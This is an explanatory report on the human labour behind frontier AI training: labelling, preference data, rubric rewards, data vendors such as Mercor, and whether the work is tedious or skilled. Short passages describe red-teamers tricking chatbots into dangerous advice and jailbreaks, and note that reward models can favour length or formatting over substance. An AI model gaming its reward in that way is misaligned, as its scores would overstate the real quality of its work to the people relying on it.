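# How the people who label data and train frontier AI models are seen: tedium, stigma, and data taken without consent

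## What people do to supply data for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies build them partly from text, images and code that people made for their own purposes, and partly from examples, ratings and tests that the companies pay data workers to make. The firms that use these workers also call them annotators, labellers, AI trainers, tutors or fellows. Data workers usually get this work through a data vendor, a company that recruits them and sells what they produce to AI developers.

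### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the developer has the model guess the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right word more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers, such as "Paris" after "the capital of France is". Pre-training therefore depends on human writing but on rather little paid labelling. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* gives two examples of the text used, Common Crawl, an archive of pages copied automatically from the public web, and The Pile, a curated collection of texts. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese account of the data trade, likens pre-training to reading through the whole library of mankind and adds that developers have nearly used up the good human text on the open web. It also describes a middle stage,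 in which the model is trained on selected code, mathematics and academic literature.

A pre-trained model writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training, also called fine-tuning, is meant to fix that, and most of the paid human work goes into it. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documents of six model families and describes the usual order of steps. First, the model learns to imitate question-and-answer pairs. Then people rate the model's alternative answers to a question, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. This second step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

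Chalkidis found that developers increasingly rely on synthetic data, which models generate, for post-training too. People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they write a smaller share of the answers.

### The kinds of task

Labelling images is the oldest and simplest kind of data work. A worker looks at a street photograph, draws a box round each person on a bicycle and tags it "cyclist", so that a driving system can learn to tell cyclists from pedestrians. A job may consist of 100 photographs or a video several hours long. The hard part is applying the rules. Privacy International mentions workers who had to decide whether a shirt reflected in a mirror counts as an item of clothing.

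A model answer is a reply that a worker writes for an AI model to imitate. The worker invents a request that a user might make, such as for help with a letter to a landlord, and then writes the reply that an excellent assistant would give.

In another task, which takes less writing, the worker reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one. These choices are called preference data. Developers commonly use thousands of them to train a second program, a reward model, which gives any answer a number *r*. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point means that about 73 people in 100 would pick A. The method needs a great many comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model can end up favouring length or tidy formatting over substance.

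A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. The worker who writes it has to state in advance what a good answer contains. A person or program then checks whether the answer meets each criterion.

Other data workers try to make a model fail, which developers call red-teaming. They ask for things it should refuse, or hide a false premise in a medical question, and record the wording that made it fail. The failures show where the model needs more training, for instance against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around its restrictions.

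The newest kind of task is building a training environment, a simulated workplace or program in which a model practises and receives a score. Suppose the model must find a duplicate payment in a company's accounts and refund it. Someone has to build a working copy of the accounting software, fill it with believable invoices, write the instructions, and write a checker that inspects the accounts afterwards. Mercor, a San Francisco data vendor, bought Deeptune in 2026 to build such environments. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody. Checkers are easy to get wrong. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software repair that pairs tasks with automatic checks. It adds that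 a review of 138 of the test's problems found substantial faults in 59.4%.

### One legal question from start to finish

An invented example shows how a person's judgement becomes a number that changes a model. A lawyer writes a question about a supplier that is three weeks late. The contract lets the buyer terminate only fourteen days after giving written notice, and the buyer gave notice five days ago. The question asks whether the buyer can terminate now. The lawyer then writes ten criteria worth ten points in total. A model answers the question, and a grader checks the answer against each criterion.

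| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the buyer cannot terminate yet | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Identifies the notice clause | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Points out that the governing law may change the answer | 1.5 | No | 0 |
| Works out that nine days remain | 1 | No | 0 |
| Says that the buyer may still claim losses from the delay | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Asks whether the notice went to the right address | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
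| Advises the buyer to keep records of its losses | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Warns against accepting late goods without protest | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| Cites no irrelevant statute | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Explains any legal terms it uses | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | | 7 |

Gunjal and colleagues turn such a list into a reward by adding the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and dividing by the sum of all the weights. The answer above earns 7/10, or 0.7.

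That number means little until the developer compares it with others. In the experiments, the model wrote sixteen answers to each question, and the training method, GRPO, judged each answer against the rest of its group. If the sixteen scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer that scores 0.7 is two standard deviations above the mean, so training makes answers like it more likely. An answer that scores 0.4 is one standard deviation below the mean, so training makes similar answers less likely. The process repeats over thousands of questions.

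Another model usually grades the attempts instead of the lawyer, which is why the criteria must be so explicit. The nearest real counterpart to the example is *PRBench*, a public test of legal and financial reasoning by the vendor Scale AI. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, or roughly six tasks and 106 criteria per person. Every rubric had between 10 and 30 criteria with weights from −10 to +10, the negative ones for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A second expert reviewed and edited each task. The team also checked the machine graders on 101 tasks. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts agreed with one another at only 0.59, and two of the three models tested agreed with the experts at about 0.60. Those two models were thus about as consistent with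 the experts as the experts were with one another.

One weakness of adding up points is that different patterns of success and failure can earn the same reward, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* observes (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a second answer finds the notice clause, misreads it, and tells the buyer to terminate today. It loses two points for the wrong conclusion and one for the missing nine days, but meets every other criterion. It also scores 7, though a client who followed it might end up in breach of contract.

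Training on real rubrics has a related limit. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on 402 requests, with an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria each. The model's mean score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts stayed unmet. Machine grading for the whole run cost about $12, so the main expense is the experts' time writing the criteria.

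Experts may not need to write every rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained one small model on rubrics from physicians and another on rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer. The two scored nearly the same on a medical test, at 34.8% and 35.9%. When the rubrics were written without the reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. Expert knowledge still mattered, but it could come from the reference answer instead of the rubric.

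### The chain from developer to worker

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe the AI industry as a network in which data vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor supply model developers. Human data workers, in turn, supply the vendors. The team used more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations, but warns that private deals do not appear in such documents. The map covers organisations, so it does not show individual workers.

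*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), iFeng's Chinese version of an article from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a woman under the pseudonym Katya who had lost her content marketing work to AI. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting work from $45 an hour. The advertisement linked to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin asked about her résumé. Some weeks later she received an offer, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing requests, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took several hours, and reviewers checked the results. The managers referred to "the client", but nobody told her which company that was or what the project was for.

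The vendor knows more than anyone else in such a chain. It holds the contract with the developer and has the worker's résumé, interview, background check and on-screen activity. The recruiter needs to know little beyond the vacancy and the rate, and the worker sometimes knows little beyond the instructions. Privacy International cites a 2023 investigation in which Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks, whose projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst", did not know that Scale AI owned the platform.

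It is harder for outsiders to tell how much developers know about the workers. Chalkidis found that developers mostly explain the form of their preference data but give few details of how they select and train the people who produce it, and that recent documents disclose less. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI practitioners, mentions several teams that experimented with better communication between engineers and annotators. Since these were experiments, such communication is probably not the norm.

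Subcontracting chains vary in length. Huxiu describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed from subcontractor to subcontractor until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The same article reports that the American vendor Handshake AI, at the other extreme, employs about 800 experts full time. Handshake is also a job portal for students, and other vendors have recruited through it. Carla McCanna, a journalism graduate, told Nieman Lab that a recruiter for the data company Outlier approached her on her university's Handshake page. She had never heard of Outlier or done data work, but the recruiter wanted her for her writing.

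### The size of the trade

More is public about Mercor than about its rivals, because reporters have seen its financial documents. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put its gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the general models that other products run on. Mercor counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its main customers. The research firm Sacra estimated that by the end of October Mercor was taking in money at a rate of $3 billion a year. In November Foody announced a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier.

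Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its gross revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but only about 30,000 work in a given week, according to the company's statement in the article on Katya. In January, Angelo (2026) reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* that Mercor had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States, and was paying out about $2 million a day. That averages $67 a day for each of the 30,000. By June, annualised revenue had reached $2 billion. Paying two-thirds of that to contractors would have come to about $3.7 million a day, or $122 each if the workforce had not grown.

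These averages may be misleading. At Mercor's stated mean rate of $86 an hour, $67 a day pays for about five and a half hours of work a week. Yet Angelo writes that some contractors work ten hours a week and others forty or more. Either a large share of the 30,000 work very little, or one of the company's figures is imprecise.

Huxiu reports that Surge AI, a quieter competitor, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, and that Scale AI was worth more than $29 billion when Meta invested in it in 2025. China has its own vendors, including UniPat, which was less than a year old in September 2026 when it was reportedly negotiating an investment at a $2.5 billion valuation. Estimates of Chinese demand differ. Huxiu puts the core budget for advanced data at one to two billion yuan (less than $300 million), whereas Forbes, as cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab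 Training*, reports that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American firms alone. The two may be counting different things, and no reliable total for the trade exists.

*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) argues that most of the labour behind AI still comes from precarious workers who do small tasks for low pay on platforms such as Appen and Clickworker.

### From image tags to professional judgement

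For years "data outsourcing" meant tagging pictures and text. The article on Katya says this changed because chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever without becoming dependable. Programming was the exception because a computer can test whether code works, which let models improve by trial and error. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so AI companies set out to create one by paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work in their fields good.

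The experiment with medical rubrics supports the same conclusion. A model trained only to imitate experts' answers scored 20.4%, well below every model trained against a rubric. An expert's answer shows one way of getting a case right, while a rubric can be used to score any number of attempts.

Researchers have also changed how they recruit annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found that crowdsourcing, in which anyone on a platform may take the task, fell from 46.7% of cases in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025. The paper covers academic studies of language technology, not the data that AI labs buy, but the data-labeling industry has moved in the same direction.

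Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that the new workforce includes doctors, lawyers and social workers. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes people who came to the work after layoffs, after freelance careers with little work, or straight from an advanced degree, and others who do it at night on top of a full-time job.

### People who supply data and people whose data companies took

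Data workers knowingly produce data for pay, and their complaints are about how much they earn, the secrecy and the lack of job security. Novelists and programmers whose work a company scraped, meaning copied automatically from websites in bulk, never agreed to any terms, and they object that nobody asked them. Better pay for annotators and licence fees for novelists would therefore address separate complaints.

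One person can belong to both groups. A journalist may find that a model learned from her old articles and then take a job correcting its prose. Other people fall somewhere between the groups. For her second project, Katya was paid to grade real conversations with a chatbot, many of them apparently from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. Those users were also supplying data, and whether they knew it depends on what the chatbot's owner had told them. Huxiu reports that Chinese buyers offer 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, about $150 to $440, for a single record of how a user behaved in an application. The company that holds the record is paid for it, and the user may not receive any of the money.

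Four groups form opinions about how AI training data is supplied, from very different positions. Data workers know the tasks but often don't know who the client is. AI engineers handle the finished data but seldom meet the people who made it. Customers, the businesses and individuals who pay for AI products, see only what the model does. Members of the public who belong to none of these groups may still have their writing or photographs in a training set.

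## Whether the work is tedious

Work is tedious when the person doing it finds it monotonous and cannot get absorbed in it. A task can be hard and still be tedious. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) describes how an annotator in Nairobi, given the name Joe, labelled footage for self-driving cars. Joe had to mark every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, frame by frame and from every camera angle, and a clip of a few seconds took eight hours. The marking takes concentration, but each frame looks much like the one before.

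Joe earned about $10 for those eight hours. Low pay is a separate complaint from tedium, since a better rate would not have made the frames more varied. Unpleasantness is also separate, because a data worker who reviews violent material may find it horrifying but not dull.

Boredom and effort are hard to tell apart, because boredom can make an easy task feel hard. *Bored participants biased data*, a paper on boredom in behavioural research, describes boredom as an unpleasant signal to do something else. People who cannot escape a boring situation often feel that concentrating takes more effort. An annotator who calls a job exhausting may therefore be doing difficult work, or simple work that boredom has made hard to concentrate on.

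### The job characteristics model

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, proposed the job characteristics model, which predicts how strongly a job will motivate people through the work itself. A job that offers little such motivation is likely to be tedious, though the model does not measure boredom. According to the model, people feel good about their work only when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about.

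Hackman and Oldham's model rates a job on five characteristics. Three of these are skill variety, the range of skills the job uses; task identity, the degree to which the worker completes a whole piece of work with a visible outcome; and task significance, the job's effect on other people. They illustrate task significance by comparing workers who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes with workers who fill small boxes with paper clips. The two jobs may need about the same skill, but the brake workers are much more likely to find theirs meaningful.

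The other two characteristics are autonomy, meaning freedom to decide when and how to do the work, and feedback, meaning clear information from the work itself about how well one is doing. The formula combines all five into a motivating potential score:

Score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Each rating runs from 1 to 7, so scores run from 1 to 343, and a job rated 4 on everything scores 64. The formula averages the first three ratings because any of them can make work meaningful, and a high rating on one can make up for a low rating on another. It then multiplies that average by the ratings for autonomy and feedback, so high ratings elsewhere can't make up for a lack of either. A job rated 1 for feedback and 7 on everything else scores 49.

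Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The score had a correlation of just under 0.5 with how motivated employees felt, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with managers' ratings of their performance was only 0.24. Employees described their jobs and their motivation on the same questionnaire, which may have inflated the higher figure.

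### Three data jobs compared

The ratings in this table are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| | Drawing boxes round cars | Writing rubrics for an unnamed client | Writing rubrics with a known purpose and reviewers' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Task identity | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Task significance | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Feedback | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Calculation | (2+2+3)/3 × 2 × 2 | (6+4+5)/3 × 3 × 2 | (6+5+6)/3 × 3 × 5 |
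| Score | about 9 | 30 | 85 |

Someone who draws boxes uses few skills, works on a fragment of a project and follows a manual. Writing a rubric takes far more skill, but an expert who writes rubrics for an unnamed client doesn't know what the finished product is for and may never hear whether a rubric was any good. Katya, the former marketing writer whose managers spoke only of "the client", worked under that kind of secrecy. If the vendor explains the purpose and passes on the reviewers' comments, the score nearly triples, even with the same expertise and instructions.

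Most of that gain comes from the comments. Returning them while keeping the purpose secret would raise the score from 30 to 75, whereas explaining the purpose without returning comments would raise it only to 34. If the formula is right, a vendor that has promised its client confidentiality could therefore make the work much less tedious without breaking the promise.

One reason for caution is that Hackman and Oldham's measure of feedback covered only what people learn about their performance from doing the job itself, not comments from supervisors and colleagues. Counting a reviewer's comments as feedback therefore stretches their definition. Those comments may still be the best substitute in data work, because someone who writes a rubric usually cannot watch a model learn from it.

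The other is the formula's use of multiplication. Hackman and Oldham also tried adding up the five ratings, and the sum predicted motivation slightly better than their formula did, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.46. They considered the difference too small to matter in practice, but the choice of method affects this comparison. The sums are 11 for drawing boxes, 20 for secret rubric-writing and 25 for rubric-writing done in the open. Secret rubric-writing is therefore closer to open rubric-writing by the sum, but closer to drawing boxes by the formula. Both methods put the jobs in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps. Secrecy and missing feedback can make expert work more tedious, but the model cannot show whether they make it as tedious as drawing boxes.

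People also differ in how much they want from a job. Hackman and Oldham measured this by asking employees to choose between imaginary jobs, such as one with important decisions to make and one with many pleasant colleagues. The motivating potential score had a correlation of 0.52 with motivation among the quarter of employees who most wanted personal growth, and 0.27 among the quarter who wanted it least. Better-educated employees tended to want more growth. If data workers are similar, the graduates and professionals vendors now recruit may mind a badly designed job more than most people.

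### An experiment on the purpose of a task

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested how knowing a job's purpose affects the people doing it. They gave 2,471 people the same data-labelling job with different explanations. They recruited 1,318 workers in the United States and 1,153 in India on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Each image had 90 cells to mark and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, and each one after that paid a cent less until the rate levelled off at 2 cents. Workers could stop whenever they liked.

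The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups. They thanked the first group and explained that cancer researchers had more images of tumour cells than they could label. They didn't tell the other two groups what the labels were for. They called the cells "objects of interest" when instructing the second group, and told the third that nobody would keep the labels.

| | Told the labels would help cancer researchers | Told no purpose | Told nobody would keep the labels |
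|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average earnings per hour | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Knowing the purpose made people more likely to start and about 23% more likely to label at least five images. They also accepted slightly lower hourly earnings, because they kept working as the rate per image fell. Knowing the purpose did not clearly improve their accuracy. The group whose labels nobody would keep did about as much work as the group that was told no purpose, but the share of cells they marked within two pixels of the centre was about 7 percentage points lower. Chandler and Kapelner point out that people have little reason to be careful when they know nobody will check.

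Workers rated the task on a five-point scale in a short questionnaire at the end. American workers who knew about the cancer research rated it 1.3 points more meaningful than those given no purpose, but only 0.3 points more enjoyable. In India, the gain was 0.6 points for meaning and smaller still for enjoyment. Knowing the purpose made the work feel more worthwhile, but clicking on 90 cells was still repetitive.

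This result is less reliable than the participation figures, because it covers only people who finished the task and stayed for the questionnaire. The effect of knowing the work's purpose may also be larger than it looks, since some workers in the other groups guessed what they were labelling. One wrote that the "objects" were probably cells and that this was quite interesting.

Chandler and Kapelner expected their findings to apply to other short jobs, such as temporary work, but not to long-term employment. A worker can easily put up with ten minutes of boring cell labeling for a good cause, but may not put up with months of it. Nobody can repeat the experiment on the same site, because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to a notice that CloudResearch's *Connect* quotes.

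### What data workers report

The largest survey of engagement, reported in *Fairness in crowdwork* (Gonzalez-Cabello, Siddiq and colleagues, 2025), also drew on Mechanical Turk. It asked workers how they felt platforms treated them. The questions covered how engaging the tasks were, how often workers could take breaks, and what proportion of accepted tasks they later regretted. The survey covered 934 workers, divided about equally between the United States, India and the rest of the world, according to *AI's Somewhat Hidden Secret*, a summary in UCLA Anderson Review, which the researchers' business school publishes.

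One in five workers thought Mechanical Turk somewhat or very unfair. Workers who found their tasks somewhat or very boring were six times as likely to call the platform unfair as those who found them more engaging. Boredom may make people feel unfairly treated, but it is also possible that workers who feel cheated lose interest in the tasks, or that a platform with dull tasks treats people badly in other ways.

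The ratings also depend on workers' alternatives. Full-time workers spent longer looking for tasks than part-timers and had less time for breaks, yet they rated Mechanical Turk as fairer. The researchers suggest that full-timers may put up with worse conditions because their alternatives are worse or do not exist. Workers without better options could also be less likely to complain of boredom. The survey was not meant to be representative. The researchers wanted people who were active on several platforms, and about 60% of respondents also had another job.

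Interviews give a better idea of what makes the work boring. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India between December 2020 and July 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. All had studied engineering or technology, and most labelled images and video for the car industry. Unlike workers on Mechanical Turk, most had worked for annotation companies with offices and fixed salaries. Nearly all had joined because they wanted to be part of the AI boom. In a job interview, one company asked a candidate which self-driving cars he liked. Many companies tested applicants' programming, but none of the annotators had to program on the job.

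The annotators' training covered how to use the labelling tools but little about AI. They then spent eight to ten hours a day on tasks, and sometimes twelve. Once they could meet the daily target, the company raised it. Drawing boxes all day must have disappointed people who had expected to work on new technology. But they complained to Wang and colleagues more about pressure, insecure contracts and the lack of a route into technical jobs than about boredom. One annotator even liked the work because it was easy and free of stress, and said that it needed only basic computer skills. The job might score badly on Hackman and Oldham's formula and still suit that annotator.

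Newer interviews suggest that this kind of work continues despite the move towards expert labour. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) reports on ten interviews so far with data workers in China and Australia. Most of them did general tasks, such as annotating audio or drawing box after box on images for drones, self-driving cars and vending machines. They reported eye strain and back pain from the long hours. Specialised tasks could pay A$400 to A$800 an hour, but they were rare and hard to get.

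The workers in Yang's interviews often did not know which company would use their labels. They did not know whether a person or an AI system assessed the results, and they had little chance to appeal. Although their work was assessed, they lacked useful feedback in the terms of the job characteristics model, because a worker can learn little from an unexplained rejection.

All ten said that as AI improved, there was less work, and the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. AI takes over the simplest tasks first, but the longer ones that remain are not necessarily less tedious. Yang finds that they often demand more from people mentally and emotionally than the work they replaced. Ten people are too few to show how common this is. Some of them took data work because disability, pregnancy or a lack of experience made it hard to find anything else, so they may have had worse jobs than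 most data workers.

None of these studies focused on the experts who write rubrics and build training environments. The best evidence on tedium is therefore about labelling, and it may not apply to the work that vendors now advertise most.

### Workers who enjoy it

Some people like training AI, especially when it involves conversation or solving problems. Dzieza interviewed a woman in Texas, identified as Anna, who talked all day to an experimental chatbot from Google DeepMind and chose the better of its two replies each time. She enjoyed the work, which paid about $14 an hour plus bonuses. She talked with it about science fiction, mathematical paradoxes and children's riddles, and its answers sometimes made her laugh.

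Even so, she had to find new things to say for about seven hours a day. Some days she could think of nothing, so she kept a notebook with two pages of topics. Her job had more variety than drawing boxes, but she had to supply much of it herself. She also had to explain which reply was better when both were badly wrong.

Lewis, another worker in Dzieza's article, had a still more demanding job at around $30 an hour. He made up complicated situations to trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice, and held scientific conversations so technical that he had to do research for them. Checking a model's programs taught him some programming. He called the work "satisfying and stimulating", but stopped after four hours at a stretch to avoid becoming mentally drained and making mistakes.

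In July 2026, The New York Times reported on a biology professor who came to find skilled data tasks draining. He was probably tired rather than bored, since he liked the tasks and wanted to keep the job. But fatigue and boredom can be hard to separate in skilled work. A task that is stimulating for an afternoon may be exhausting as a daily routine, and may also grow duller with practice. Hackman and Oldham describe research in which people became less alert as a situation grew familiar, and more alert again when they returned to it after a rest. They were unsure whether switching between tasks could keep people alert for long.

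The change Lewis most wanted was more information about what happened "on the other end", partly because it might help him make a career of the work. So even someone who finds the tasks absorbing can miss knowing their purpose and result. Dzieza contrasts such jobs with what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which have no real purpose. Data work does have one, but often nobody tells the workers what it is. Victor, a worker in Kenya, once stayed up for 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds, and had no idea what the labels were for.

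Simple labelling can also be absorbing for those who find some craft in it. One of the Indian annotators found that he made fewer mistakes if he looked through a whole folder of images before labelling any, then went over each image from one side to the other. Another spent two weeks discovering all the keyboard shortcuts in the company's software and was proud of it. Both methods made the work better or faster, but the companies taught neither in their initial training. These annotators had found a little of the autonomy and feedback their jobs otherwise lacked.

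Accounts like these leave out people who quit, as would a survey of working annotators, so they probably make the work look less tedious than it is. Joe later ran training camps in Nairobi for 50 new annotators every two weeks, and more than half usually left before the end. Joe explained that some people cannot stay in one place for long and that the work "is very boring". But these recruits were learning to draw squares round motorcycles and sort clothes in selfies, so their reaction is weak evidence about a job like Lewis's.

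### Whether outsiders misjudge it

Outsiders who spend some time watching a job can describe it fairly well. Hackman and Oldham's researchers watched each job for one or two hours and rated it on the five characteristics. The typical correlation between their ratings and those of the people who did the job was 0.65, which is good agreement but far from perfect. These ratings describe the job and don't measure how it feels to do it.

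In a more recent study, *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate computer tasks they knew well. The workers rated whether a task was pointless, whether it allowed any freedom, how happy it made them, and how much creativity or moral judgement it needed. For comparison, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then rated the tasks while playing the part of a worker.

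One of the tasks was to review, classify and record survey data for computer analysis, which is close to what many data workers do. The model rated it as a routine procedure with few emotional demands, whereas a human rater emphasised its creativity and moral judgement. Ranjit and colleagues regard both views as reasonable. The example is weak evidence that outsiders see drudgery where insiders see skill, because disagreements of two points or more on the five-point scale occurred in only 0.87% of tasks. The model differed from the workers by about 1.1 points on average, and the workers, who know the tasks well, differed from one another by about 1.0.

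A model that has read a lot about work and is playing a worker is also a poor stand-in for a member of the public, because most people have never watched anyone label data. Confidentiality rules make it hard for workers to describe the job. Dzieza found that companies repeatedly warned annotators not to discuss their work with anyone, even friends. Outsiders have to guess what the job is like from news reports, advertisements and the pay.

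People who haven't done the work can easily misjudge how hard it is. Dzieza signed up with the platform Remotasks and chose a task that seemed simple, labelling clothes in photographs from social media, but passed the test only after many wrong answers. The instructions for the paid work then ran to 43 printed pages, with rules such as labelling leggings but not tights. One annotator described the job as having to think like a robot. Someone who imagines such work as mindless underestimates the effort it takes but may well be right that it is tedious.

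It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake about expert work and assume it is interesting. Some lawyers and biologists who earn high hourly rates for testing advanced AI models do have interesting jobs. But outsiders can't see whether these experts know who the client is, whether they ever receive reviewers' comments, or how many nearly identical rubrics they write in a week.

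## Whether the work is skilled

"Skilled" has at least four meanings in arguments about data work. It can mean that the worker holds a credential, such as a medical licence, or that the work takes judgement because the instructions don't settle every case. It can also mean that the worker has become good at the task through practice, or would be hard to replace.

A task can be skilled in one of these ways and not in another. A heart surgeon, despite having an impressive credential, would probably be slower and less accurate at first at drawing boxes round motorbikes than Joe, the annotator in Nairobi, who has had practice. Judging a chatbot's work can take knowledge and judgement but no credential. Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, lists no degree requirement in its job adverts *Data Annotation Specialist, Data Science* (2026) and *Data Annotation Specialist, Generalist* (2026),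 although the data science job has a higher experience level.

How hard a worker is to replace depends partly on how many other people can do the job. Almost anyone can record everyday sentences in their own language, but a company that needs a language with few speakers online may struggle to find a second person. Judging whether a chatbot was right to send a patient with chest pain to hospital takes years of training, but thousands of doctors could do it, so the company could easily replace any one of them.

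### When a crowd can replace an expert

Instead of hiring an expert, a company can ask several ordinary workers the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers, five workers answer independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

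The 10 is the number of ways to pick which three workers are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick which four. The majority is right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single worker. If each worker is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 41% of the time, which is worse than a single worker.

| Chance that each worker is right | One worker | Majority of five | Majority of fifteen |
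|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 45% | 45% | 41% | 35% |

A majority vote of fifteen of the better workers is as accurate as one expert who is right 95% of the time, so the choice between them depends on price. No number of the weaker workers could match the expert, because each extra vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

People can do worse than a coin toss on questions where a wrong answer looks right. In the earlier contract example, many people would say that the buyer could terminate, and overlook the nine days still to run. A crowd succeeds when the right answer is also the most popular one. With more than two possible answers, this can happen even if only 45% of people choose the right one, provided the mistakes are spread out. If there are five options and the other 55% of votes divide evenly among the four wrong ones, each wrong option gets only about 14%.

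This is why crowds were good enough for much of the older labelling work. In 2008 Snow and co-authors showed that the combined judgements of non-experts could match expert quality on a range of language tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) credits that result with making crowdsourcing a standard way to build training data and tests. Most people who can read a sentence can tell whether it sounds angry, and combining their answers cancels out occasional slips. Combining answers helps less with a question like whether two drugs are safe together, because most people don't know and many of them may make the same wrong guess.

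### What experts have produced

HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, is a good example of what companies now ask experts to do. Its rubrics were written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about 19 conversations and 185 criteria per physician. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical test, points out that models generated most of the conversations. The physicians' main contribution was to decide what a good reply would contain.

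For the other test, GDPval, professionals turned their own past work into tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. OpenAI accepted only people with at least four years in their occupation, and they averaged 14. It also looked for promotions and management experience, and required a video interview and a background check. Even people with long careers had to learn how to write the tasks, through training and a quiz. Experts then reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average.

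Other professionals compared the results without knowing which came from a person and which from a model, and a single comparison took more than an hour. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested in 2025, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. But Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that required private software or talking to other people, and tasks that depended heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to put into words. The tasks therefore may not have covered what makes an experienced professional hardest to replace.

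OpenAI followed HealthBench with a harder version, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for medical staff, reports that 190 physicians contributed and that 525 of 15,079 candidate examples were included in the test. For each example, one physician held the conversation with the chatbot and wrote the rubric, another reviewed both, and remaining doubts were settled in a final stage. In about a third of the final examples, the physician was trying to make the model fail.

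OpenAI also asked doctors in the relevant specialties to answer the questions themselves. They had unlimited time and access to the web, but could not use AI.

| Kind of task | Doctors | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 42.7 | 51.0 | about 51.0 |
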